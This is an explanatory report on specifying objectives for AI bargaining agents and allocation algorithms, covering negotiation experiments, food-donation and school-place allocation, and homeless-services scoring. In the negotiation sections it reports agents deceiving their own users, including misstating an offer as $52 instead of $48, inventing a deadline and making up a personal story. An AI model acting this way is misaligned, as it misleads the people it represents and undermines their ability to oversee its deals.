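| Ben's agent | $20,300 | $21,200 | $20,600 | $20,700 |
| Average | $19,850 | $20,650 | $20,250 | $20,250 |

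If Ana's agent had met only seller 1 and Ben's only seller 2, Ana would seem to be $1,800 better at this. Against the same three opponents, her lead is $900. The rest came mostly from seller 2's tougher instructions. Each price then breaks down into four parts:

$$\text{price} = \text{overall average} + \text{buyer's effect} + \text{seller's effect} + \text{remainder}$$

For Ana's agent and seller 2, the first three parts add up to $20,250 − $450 + $400 = $20,200. The actual price was $20,100, leaving a remainder of −$100, which includes the language model's randomness and anything peculiar to that pair of instructions. In this table, the authors' effects account for about 98% of the variation in price, measured by squared differences from the overall average.

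In the real experiment, eLLMo reports that differences between the people who wrote the instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in how the two sides divided the $4,000, a large share given that they had identical goals, information and software. But each person submitted only one final text per role, so the figure can't show whether someone who did well would do well again with a new draft.

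In their slides, Imas and colleagues also report that embeddings (lists of numbers that summarize what a text means) explained 63% of the variation, while the instruction writers' personal characteristics explained 16.9%. It is unclear from the slides whether these are shares of all the variation or only of the variation between writers, so it would be unsafe to subtract one from the other. It makes sense that the text explained more, because the agents learned about the writers only through the text. Personality or gender could therefore affect the price only by changing what people wrote.

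According to eLLMo, outcomes varied more when AI agents bargained than when people bargained for themselves, although many people had expected agents to make outcomes more alike. The variance was 16.5% higher, which makes the typical distance from the average about 8% larger. The difference is modest, and the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* cautiously describes it as greater dispersion "if anything". A likely reason is that people divided the money equally more often, in about 35% of their deals compared with about 14% of those between agents. Agents presumably had less reason to do so unless their instructions mentioned it.

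### Unequal skill in instructing agents

*Agentic Interactions* introduces the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's objective. The car's price only divides a fixed sum between buyer and seller, so every dollar gained by someone who writes better instructions comes from the other party. If such agents became common, people who write poor instructions could lose a little on every purchase.

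It's less clear who would have machine fluency. eLLMo treats it as the part of the results that personal characteristics don't explain, but the abstract by Imas and colleagues says that people's types predict it. Both say that familiar patterns can reverse when agents do the bargaining. In eLLMo, women did worse than men as sellers when they bargained for themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's.

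The term may also combine two skills. Someone who knows to open low and concede slowly will write better instructions than someone who doesn't, even if both are equally good at communicating with software. To separate the two skills, researchers would need the same people to bargain both in person and through an agent, but the sample sizes suggest that a different group did each.

A related idea is "specification hazard", which arises when a model fills gaps in its instructions in line with an objective that their author can't inspect. Economists usually worry that a hired agent, such as an estate agent, will make too little effort, which commissions and bonuses are meant to prevent. Nobody can pay a language model a commission, so the instruction has to serve as the whole contract. Imas and colleagues point out that such a contract is always incomplete, because no author can foresee every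 situation.

Two invented instructions show how this can happen in the car market. One seller writes, "Get the best price you can, but don't lose the sale." Another writes, "Open at $21,800, come down by at most $200 a round, and refuse anything below $20,000 until the last round." Both sellers want as much money as possible. If a buyer's agent offers $18,400 in the second round and calls it final, the first seller's agent has a good reason to accept, since a $400 gain is better than nothing. The second seller's agent would keep bargaining, because its instruction rules out anything below $20,000 that early. Both agents followed their instructions, so the first seller could read the whole transcript and find no error.

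This is underspecification with an opponent added, and the other side's agent can steer the vagueness in its own favour.

### A market run entirely by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), participants chose their own goals, whereas the researchers supplied the goal in the car experiment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each participant's answers shaped the standing instructions for their agent. The participants were therefore the specifiers, although they didn't write the final instructions.

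The agents then traded for a week on the company's messaging system, posting listings, making offers and closing deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend this arrangement outside an experiment. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the goods.

Short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew. One person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic was struck by how accurately the agent had guessed his taste, but the purchase also broke a rule too obvious for him to mention, which was not to buy something he already had. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a story about having just moved house.

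Anthropic secretly ran the market four times with the same people and instructions. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. This random assignment makes the comparison between models much stronger evidence than most on bargaining agents.

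Opus earned sellers $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item and saved buyers $2.45, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, with the same buyer and seller, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic notes that the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they could overstate the advantage if Opus also found better opportunities.

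### A worse deal that people didn't notice

After the four runs, participants saw their results from each without knowing which models had produced them. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction, rated separately, was only 0.2 points out of 7 higher for Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

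This is some of the most direct evidence that people can trust a poor agent without realizing it is poor. The participants had real belongings at stake and had set their own goals, and random assignment shows that the weaker model cost them money. They could also compare four outcomes side by side, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one.

Still, the nearly identical fairness scores don't establish that people failed to notice Opus's advantage. If 1 meant "unfair to the buyer" and 7 "unfair to the seller", someone who noticed it might give an Opus sale a 3 and an Opus purchase a 5, so the average would be 4 even if everyone had noticed. The scores wouldn't cancel out this way if the ends of the scale meant "unfair to me" and "unfair to the other person", but Anthropic's description doesn't make clear which scale it used.

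The ranking of whole runs is a better test. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. This is consistent with people not noticing the difference, but the sample is small. Even if 70% of people preferred their Opus results, a test with 28 people would fail to detect that preference about half the time.

Some of the 11 may also have ranked correctly by their own standards. Over five or six deals each, the price difference comes to around $14 per person, which someone could reasonably give up for a bundle with the book they had been looking for. Nothing in the ratings suggests that people noticed the worse prices, but that doesn't prove they were fooled about what they cared about.

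The participants were also unusual. As employees of an AI company, they were probably more aware than most people that small models are weaker, but they may have been more inclined to trust Claude. They were spending a gift from their employer and trading with colleagues. One told the interviewer it was "important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". People buying from strangers with their own money might look harder for signs of a bad deal.

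They would still need something to compare the price with. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of agents that bargain over supply contracts, compares their results with the outcome that game theory predicts for perfectly rational parties. A person selling a bike has no such benchmark. Anthropic found the $27 difference only because it ran the same sale more than once with different models. A service could similarly have a second model bargain over the same item in simulation and show the user both prices.

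### Whether the instructions matter

Much of the apparent conflict between Project Deal and the car experiment comes from differences in what they measured. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that it made no significant difference whether people asked for aggressive bargaining, and concluded that the choice of model mattered much more. Anthropic acknowledges some tension with the car experiment, in which Imas and colleagues found that what people wrote in their instructions mattered a great deal.

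Anthropic tested one feature of the instructions, whether they asked for an aggressive agent. Claude read the interviews and judged which participants had asked for one, such as the participant who said to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The ranges in the table are rough 95% intervals, calculated for this report from the published estimates and p-values.

| Comparison | Effect on price | Approximate range |
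| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus instead of Haiku, selling | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, buying | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Aggressive instructions, selling (allowing for the asking price) | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Aggressive instructions, buying | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

The last row is consistent with aggressive instructions saving buyers $2.45, the same amount the better model saved them, but also with costing them several dollars. The experiment was therefore too small to show that style doesn't matter. The comparison of styles is also less reliable than the comparison of models, because people chose their own style while Anthropic assigned the models at random.

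The third row also leaves out the asking price, which was probably the part of the instructions that mattered most and is far more precise than "be tough". Before adjusting for asking prices, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item. Nearly all of this difference came from the asking prices they gave in their interviews, which were about $26 higher on average.

Some of those sellers may have owned better things, so the $6 may not be due entirely to higher asking prices. But one item suggests that the asking price itself has an effect. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after several agents bid for it. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35 after a buyer negotiated the price down. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found a strong correlation between an agent's opening offer and its final payout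 across seven bargaining games.

Style can also affect results, though it may take a large sample to detect this. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which participants wrote and refined instructions for agents that then held over 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. According to MIT Sloan, the scenarios included a rental contract and a job offer. A friendly agent may find trades that suit both sides in negotiations like these, which have several terms to settle, but there is less room for such trades when the only issue is the price of a used snowboard.

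Project Deal's interviews may also have evened out differences in skill. Everyone answered questions from the same interviewer, which asked about prices and prompted people who gave vague answers. In the car experiment, participants had to work out for themselves what a negotiating agent needs to know. If this explanation is right, a good interview could protect less fluent people. Nobody has tested this directly. A simple test would have some participants write their own instructions and others answer an interviewer, then let all their agents trade in one market.

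The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether better models matter. Imas and colleagues' slides report that better models made little difference. This may be because everyone in their market had the same model. If the buyer's and seller's agents both improve, the gains can cancel out, because there is still only $4,000 to divide. In Project Deal's mixed runs, some people had a better model than the person they were dealing with. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied that kind of mismatch in *The Automated but Risky Game*. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents in their retail simulations tended to pay around 2% more than in evenly matched negotiations.

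A person can lose money because of a poor instruction, a weak model or both, and the cause can't be identified from the price alone. A seller who forgot to mention an asking price can't fix that by paying for a better model, but rewriting the instruction won't help much if the other side has a better model.

### Advice or delegation

One way to catch such problems is to have the agent suggest moves and let the person decide. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared this with full delegation. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three, using chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Players took turns proposing a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could each accept or decline.

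Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had planned. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could play any turn without help. They wrote no instructions, because the researchers had fixed the value of every chip and defined success as the value gained from trading.

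The table gives the group's gain as a percentage of the largest gain possible through trading. In an earlier study with the same game, groups without AI reached 53.7%.

| Help available | Change in the group's gain, in percentage points | Players who would choose it again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisor | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 19% |
| None | – | 21% |

People preferred the Advisor by a wide margin, although it barely improved the results. Many said they liked keeping control. The Delegate's lead in the table is suggestive rather than conclusive, because its p-value rose from 0.034 to about 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of help.

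Zhu, Thain and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what people prefer and what works best. For a single player, though, the preference was not obviously a mistake. In games where the Delegate was available, players who never used it to propose a trade gained slightly more (21.8% of the maximum) than those who did (20.1%). Both did better than players in the all-human groups, who averaged 17.9%. The Delegate tended to offer large trades that were good for the other side, so players could benefit from other people's use of it without using it themselves. These differences between individuals could be due to chance.

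The Advisor could have proposed the same trades, since it ran on the same model, but human control mostly hindered trading in this game. Players sent the Advisor's offers unchanged only about 71% of the time, and the researchers think the players' edits removed some of the unusual but valuable offers.

That result depends on the agent knowing exactly what each chip was worth to the player. The agent that bought the second snowboard didn't have that information. If it had asked for approval, its owner would have stopped the purchase immediately. This benefit of an Advisor can't appear in a game where the agent already knows the player's full objective. People who want to keep control may be thinking of everyday cases like the snowboard purchase.

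Pan and colleagues tested agents that bargain alone but can consult their users. Across 11,200 simulated negotiations, agents with a user available earned 13.7% more on average than agents that got the same preferences in writing at the start. When users talked with the agent before the bargaining began and gave only neutral replies afterward, the gain was 7.0%, about half as large. Users who gave neutral replies throughout produced no gain, so the benefit came from what users said.

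The gain ranged from about 36% in a simple sale to 1.4% in a used-car sale and roughly zero in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. Only one side had a user in these tests, so some of the advantage would probably disappear if both sides had one. Software played every user, as in most tests of the planning tools.

Consultation also gave agents the opportunity to mislead or unduly pressure the people they represented, which they did in 14.3% of the games with a user. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between such behaviour and the payout, so users could not infer from a good price that their agent had been honest.

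The simulated users could not see the messages between the two agents, so they could not catch the false $52. A real service could show the other side's latest offer next to the agent's summary. The user would then approve the actual terms, even if the agent had described them wrongly.

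## Food donations and school places: stakeholders' preferences as the objective

Each bargaining agent in the previous section worked for one person, but a system that shares out food or school places affects many people who want different things. One way to set its objective is to combine all their preferences. The idea comes from participatory design, which began in Scandinavian workplaces. *WeBuildAI*, by Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, dates participatory design to the 1960s, though researchers ran its best-known early projects with trade unions in the 1970s. The aim was to give workers power over new technology as well as to produce better tools.

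*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 AI projects that described themselves as participatory. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, such as how the software explains its results, but only eight let them influence the model, such as its features or objective. If participation is meant to give people power, it matters how much of the system their answers can change, and in most of these projects they could change very little.

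### A model for each person

WeBuildAI, published in 2019, let participants shape the objective. Lee and colleagues built it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that passes on surplus food from shops and canteens. When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks a recipient organization, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. 412 Food Rescue wanted to spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving that was worth.

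Over a year, the researchers put this question to three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six donors and seven volunteers. Two of the volunteers were a couple who shared a model, which made 23 models in total. Counting the couple as one participant, 15 of the 23 completed every session.

Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions, each showing two possible recipients for a donation. One might be 10 minutes away in an area with a 10% poverty rate, and the other 30 minutes away in an area with a 40% rate. Software then looked for the weights that best explained each person's choices. With only these two factors, the model would be

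$$\text{score} = -\,\text{minutes} + w \times \text{poverty rate}$$

where $w$ is how many extra minutes of driving the person would accept for one more percentage point of poverty. If $w$ is 0.5, the near recipient scores −5 and the far one −10, so the food goes to the near one. If $w$ is 1, they score 0 and 10, and the food goes to the far one. The real models had up to eight factors, including the recipient's size and how long ago it last received a donation. The researchers chose the factors from earlier interviews with the same groups, keeping those with reliable data.

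Participants then wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor, and compared it with the fitted model. Ten of the 15 preferred the fitted model and five preferred their own rule. Among the 14 people with full results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new questions, compared with 78% for the handwritten rules. This test favours the fitted models because they were trained on the same kind of question.

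One man from a recipient organization kept his own rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers, while the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, not from individual cases. On that view, his 50 answers are a poor standard for judging the rule.

### Counting the votes

For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count. With $m$ options, the option in position $k$ earns $m-k$ points, so with three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. These rankings represent different people, whereas the Social Choice Language Model described earlier combined clauses typed by one person.

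Groups also have different numbers of votes. In this invented example, everyone within a group agrees:

| Group | Votes | Nearby pantry | Shelter | After-school club |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | 46 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organizations | 24 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Donors | 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total with one vote per group | | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the votes above | | 116 | 87 | 97 |

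The after-school club would win if the groups counted equally, but the staff's 46 votes give the food to the nearby pantry.

The table shows the actual vote shares, which the participants set. All but one thought influence should depend on a person's role, and the researchers averaged their proposals. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave the most weight to the staff, who know the whole operation, and the least to donors. Each group's votes were divided evenly among its members, so each staff member had about 15 votes, each person from a recipient organization had three, and each donor had just under two.

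The researchers chose the Borda count themselves. Participants generally liked it, but three of them had trouble thinking of an alternative, so the group's approval is weak evidence that participants would have chosen it.

The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them, and the researchers planned to include clients later. Delgado and colleagues found such stand-ins in many projects and doubt that they can represent others reliably. For instance, a pantry manager may want regular deliveries, while a client may care more about food that suits a medical diet.

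### A test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the combined models on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the results with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Combined models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
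| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the drives. So the conflict between fairness and short drives, which was the reason for consulting everyone, hardly appeared in the results. Busy dispatchers had probably relied on memory and kept returning to the same recipients, which left room to improve both fairness and driving.

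If so, a simple formula written by one staff member might have achieved much of the same gain. The researchers didn't test one, so the results don't show that participation improved the allocation. The simulation accounted for opening hours and types of food, but in practice a recipient can turn down a delivery and volunteers may not sign up for a long drive.

Participation had clearer effects on the people involved. Staff discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized recipients while others favoured large ones. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. Many participants came to trust the organization more. One volunteer trusted it less after seeing that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which seems a reasonable response.

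### Priorities that change during the questions

One staff member's two models differed. She favoured short drives when she compared pairs of recipients with daily operations in mind, but poor areas when she wrote a scoring rule. She eventually chose the model fitted to her comparisons as more practical, but it's hard to say that either model shows what she "really" wanted.

Participants' priorities can also change while they are using a single method. An academic who had worked on a system for allocating resources told Delgado and colleagues that modelling participants was like "trying to hit a moving target", because many ended the process with very different priorities from those they began with. Someone might start out wanting resources close to home, then begin to wonder during the comparisons whether poverty should matter too.

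Suppose a participant's early answers fit a $w$ of 0.2 and the later ones a $w$ of 1. A model fitted to all the answers might have a $w$ near 0.6 and so vote for the near recipient, although the participant would now choose the far one. The method Lee and colleagues used assumes that a person's weights are fixed and that inconsistent answers are random noise, so it can't detect a change of mind. They partly solved this by letting people answer more questions and retrain their models, which 13 participants did.

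The later answers may not always be better. A participant may have thought harder about who needs food, or may have seen a poverty rate in 50 questions and concluded that it was supposed to matter. Repeating some of the questions a few weeks later would help show whether the new priorities last.

A designer who talks to participants could at least ask why their answers changed. But the same academic said that colleagues who specialized in working with users had done most of the talking with participants: "I hardly got to talk to them at all". In Delgado and colleagues' review, 57 of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values consulted them only once, so most had no second set of answers to compare.

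### Ranking schools in San Francisco

Families in San Francisco had a much narrower role. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, studied the system that the city's school district introduced in 2011. Families could rank as many of the 72 elementary schools as they liked, and an algorithm assigned the places. Children with a sibling at a school had priority for it, followed by children from areas where schools had the lowest test scores, and a lottery broke ties.

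The algorithm was a version of Top Trading Cycles, which lets children exchange their priorities. If Leo has priority at school 1 but prefers school 2, and Mia has priority at school 2 but prefers school 1, each gets the other's place. In theory, no family can get a better result by misreporting its preferences, but some parents still tried to game the system, and they gave each other conflicting advice, such as to list as many schools as possible or only two. None of the 13 parents Robertson and colleagues interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm.

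The algorithm's objective was to satisfy the families' rankings as far as places and priorities allowed. The district's goals were different. It wanted to reduce racial isolation, give children fair access to opportunities and make the process transparent. Data on 4,594 kindergarten applicants in 2017 show the gap:

| | Children with priority because of their area | Other children |
| --- | --- | --- |
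| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average number of schools ranked | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Third-graders meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

The system did extremely well at giving children in the priority group their first choice. But these children still went to schools with lower test results, and the board found that segregation had increased since 2011. In December 2018 the board voted to redesign the system. A better algorithm with the same objective would not have solved the problem, because the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first choice.

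### What a ranking leaves out

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, use this case to argue that ranking fixed options gives people too little say, and gives some people less than others. They object to three assumptions: that people already have settled preferences about the options, that these preferences include everything that matters to them, and that combining them produces what is best for the group.

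They argue that the voice is insufficient because families can't express some requests by ranking existing schools. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council, for example, wanted high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good school. Families could influence who got each place, but not how many good places there were or what the system's goal was.

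Parents don't have an equal say because ranking schools takes time and because some families can't realistically use every school they are offered. One parent, who had no car and whose kindergartner had special needs, told the researchers that a district counsellor had suggested a school three blocks uphill. If that parent leaves the school off the list, the algorithm treats the omission as a preference, just as it would if the family disliked the teaching.

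The shorter lists in the table are weaker evidence of inequality than they may seem, because families in the priority group nearly always got their first choice and had little reason to research and rank a dozen schools. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that they interviewed too few low-income, Black and Hispanic families, who are among the people the argument concerns. In all 12 households that answered a survey about their background, at least one parent had a bachelor's degree. The argument about the supply of good schools is more convincing and doesn't depend on the lists or the interviews.

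Robertson and Salehi want to keep preferences, and suggest that families could weight factors such as distance and language programmes, help to decide the order of the priority groups, and discuss the goals in public. Parents who weighted factors wouldn't have to tour dozens of schools. But judging by the food-rescue worker's two models, people may give different answers about abstract factors than about particular places, so the district would need to check the weights against some choices between actual schools.

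### The end of the school lottery

The district's first plan for a replacement was to let families choose only among schools in their zone. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) quotes a summary of Lo and colleagues' research behind the plan. They had worked with the district since 2019, and they simulated several policies and found that none was best on every goal. Zones with reserved places reduced the concentration of minority students in high-poverty schools and kept children near home, but gave families less choice. Citywide choice with reserved places and priority by distance could reduce segregation further, but made it harder for families to predict where their child would go.

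The board approved the zone plan in 2020, but the lottery was still in use six years later. On October 13, 2026, the board voted for a different system that would guarantee every child a place at a neighbourhood school. Boehm (2026) reports in *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery* that the vote was five to two and that families could still apply to some special programmes, such as language immersion. According to the district's announcement, which Roth also quotes, the vote only sets a direction. The board plans a final vote on April 13, 2027, and the change would begin with children enrolling for the 2028–29 school year.

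Both final options would have ended the requirement to rank schools, according to KQED's *San Francisco Prepares to End Its Public School Lottery System*. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* that the board chose the option with less support from parents. The other option would have kept more choice. KQED also found that parents in underfunded areas feared for their local schools, and Boehm (2026) reports in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many families doubt the new system will work.

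The district has promised to invest in schools in every neighbourhood, starting with the most underserved. The advisory council had asked for something close to this, and the investment matters more under the new system because most children will have fewer ways to go elsewhere. The new system's effect on segregation is uncertain. San Francisco's neighbourhoods are segregated, but under the lottery many schools became more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them.

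### Residents who set a budget's weights

In the Swiss city of Winterthur, residents had more control over the objective. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes a committee that distributes a foundation's money to cultural projects. The organizers invited residents by lot, and 38 of those who accepted stayed on the committee. They agreed on eight aims, such as helping newcomers to the cultural scene, and each member distributed points among the aims to set their weights. Curiosity and learning received the largest weight, at 19%, and tradition and history the smallest, at 6%.

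They also chose how much of the budget should follow individual votes and how much the aims. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, but the average was almost exactly half, so they split the budget evenly. On the day of the decision, small groups gave projects points for how well they served each aim, and each person then distributed 20 points of their own.

The algorithm gives every resident an equal virtual budget and every aim a budget based on its weight. It funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together. Suppose a project costs 6,000 francs and has three supporters, with these invented figures:

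| Supporter | Virtual budget | Strength of support (0 to 1) | Offer | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First resident | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Second resident | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| "Newcomers" aim | 8,000 | 0.75 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

The offers total 12,000 francs, twice the cost, so each supporter pays half of what they offered. They then have less to spend on other projects, which prevents a majority from deciding the whole budget. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing where their virtual money went.

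The committee funded 43 of 121 projects for a total of 378,901 francs. If the organizers had funded the projects with the most points until the money ran out, they would have funded 35 using only individual votes, or 33 using only group points. Yang and Scheurer also report that the final selection scored higher on the committee's aims, with 86 points against 71 and 68.5 for the other two. All three selections average about two points per project, so the gain came from funding more, cheaper projects, not from choosing projects that fit the aims better.

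Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 30 were at least fairly satisfied with their opportunities to take part. Some admitted they didn't understand the method, and one of them found it reassuring that "somehow everything was taken into account". Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of understanding. Yang also helped design the process and Scheurer works for the foundation, so an outside evaluation would be useful.

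Ten of the 32 said the algorithm had influenced their decisions. One stopped giving individual votes to personal favourites, and another removed projects that already had strong group support. These are sensible tactics, but they mean someone's points don't simply measure how much they like a project. A designer who later used the points to model residents' tastes would get some of them wrong.

### What free text would add

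None of these systems turned free text into an objective, though text could supply people's reasons, which comparisons and rankings lack. Suppose two families both rank school A above school B, one because they can walk to A and the other because A teaches Mandarin. If the district starts a bus service to B, the first family might switch and the second would not. The district can't predict this from their identical rankings, but it could if each family wrote a sentence explaining its choice.

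Text also lets people bring up things that the designers left out. A 412 Food Rescue worker mentioned that a particular recipient loves peaches and makes pies with them. None of the model's factors covers that, which is one reason participants were glad that a dispatcher still makes the final choice. A parent could write "we have no car" or ask for a better school nearby. An algorithm that assigns existing places can't create a good school, so the request for one is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

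Free text is less precise than comparisons about trade-offs. As with the nurse's "Prioritize older patients", a language model would have to choose the weight. It would do so for all 23 participants, so a tendency to choose mild weights, for example, could push all the votes in the same direction. With comparisons, participants reveal the trade-off themselves. They also all give the same kind of answer, while free text could give more influence to people who write well.

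The Winterthur committee provides limited evidence on how well text predicts choices. Before the workshop, members described their ideal project in writing and rated about 30 real proposals. A rating one standard deviation higher raised the odds that a member later gave a project points by 69%. A one-standard-deviation increase in the similarity between the member's description and the proposal raised the odds by 12%, which could be due to chance. Software measured only how similar the texts were, so this result doesn't show that text is useless. For example, a member might describe an ideal theatre project but then decide that the best proposal was a concert.

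The two forms can also be combined. Lee and colleagues used interviews to find out which factors mattered and comparisons to set their weights. A language model could reduce the work of the first step by reading what hundreds of people write. The study's 50 new questions could also be used to test how well text works alone. Participants would describe their priorities in a paragraph, a language model would turn each paragraph into weights, and researchers would measure how many of that person's answers the weights predict. The baseline would be the 78% achieved by the handwritten rules.

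## Homeless services and child welfare: who decides what the system is for

At 412 Food Rescue, staff at the recipient organizations spoke for the people who ate the food. A tool that lets a caseworker type a goal similarly relies on the caseworker to speak for the people it affects. Homeless services and child protection are a severe test of this arrangement because caseworkers there can turn people away from housing or help remove their children. Agencies and developers chose the objectives of the systems described here, and nobody typed in goals. Researchers later asked frontline workers and the people they serve what they thought of those objectives.

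### Policy made one case at a time

Michael Lipsky called such workers "street-level bureaucrats" in a book first published in 1980. The term covers teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal directly with the public and have some freedom in applying the rules. He argued that they make policy, because their daily decisions determine what people get.

He did not think this freedom always helps clients. Caseloads are too large for individual attention, so workers develop routines for sorting people quickly. Some routines are fair and thoughtful, while others come from stereotypes or convenience. The Russell Sage Foundation, the book's publisher, notes that such routines can divert a policy from its aim and undermine even-handed treatment. Workers also lower their expectations to match what the job allows, and may come to believe that clients are getting the best anyone could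 offer. A caseworker who sincerely describes what clients need may therefore describe only what the agency can supply.

When a worker types a judgement into an optimizer, the software applies it to people the worker has never met. Suppose a caseworker has learned to worry when clients stop going to hospital, because four of the last five who stopped had moved into tents and were getting sicker. The caseworker types "Prioritize people whose hospital visits have suddenly stopped", and the software applies this to all 200 people in the county who fit the description. If 150 of them stopped because they had recovered or moved away, three-quarters of the people who move up the list are the wrong ones. The caseworker could have told the cases apart by asking around, but a formula based on hospital records can't. Colleagues who would have judged differently also no longer get to decide.

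A written rule has one clear advantage, which is that other people can read it and object. It's much harder to challenge a hunch.

### Most vulnerable or most likely to benefit

People in homeless services could all agree to "help the people who need it most" and still disagree about whom to help, because the phrase can mean the most vulnerable people or those who would benefit most. Suppose two households want the same place in transitional housing, which offers long-term accommodation with support. The first household's chance of becoming homeless again within two years is 80% if it gets only an emergency shelter and 75% if it gets the place. For the second household, the chance is 50% with only a shelter and 20% with the place. The first household is more vulnerable, but transitional housing would reduce the second household's risk by six times as many percentage points.

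*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) points out that policy often calls for frontline workers to put the most vulnerable first, while their employers judge them by results such as how many households stay housed.

Members of the public disagree about this too. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which 458 online participants chose one household from each pair they were shown. Some tended to favour the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness, and others the one at lower risk. Seeing risk predictions strengthened these tendencies and moved undecided participants towards the lower-risk household.

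The researchers then gave language models the same pairs. Given only the risk predictions, GPT-3.5 nearly always favoured the more vulnerable household, while the other seven models favoured the one with better prospects. The prompt asked which household to "prioritize" without saying on what principle. These models are now old, and newer ones may choose differently. But if a caseworker typed only "prioritize", the principle applied would still depend on which model the agency had bought.

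Caseworkers' decisions don't follow the official scores closely either. In data from St. Louis, the main vulnerability questionnaire predicted who received intensive housing with an accuracy of 0.69 for single adults, 0.53 for families and 0.51 for young people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is partly because suitable housing may not be available when someone applies, and partly because caseworkers use discretion. An earlier study by three of the same researchers found that caseworkers sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that gained more from intensive help.

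That finding is a good argument for letting workers make exceptions, but a weaker one for letting them write the objective. US federal policy requires homeless services to consider vulnerability when they allocate housing, so a caseworker who typed "choose whoever will benefit most" could be replacing a principle set through a political process.

### A housing score and the people it ranks

Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a score that a US county had used for over two years to allocate housing. The housing that became available each year could take fewer than half of the county's homeless people. When someone applies, a worker presses a button and the software retrieves the person's government records. It then predicts three outcomes within 12 months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency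 room visits, a psychiatric hospital stay paid for by public insurance, and a jail booking. The software turns these predictions into a score from 1 to 10, which determines the applicant's place on the waiting lists.

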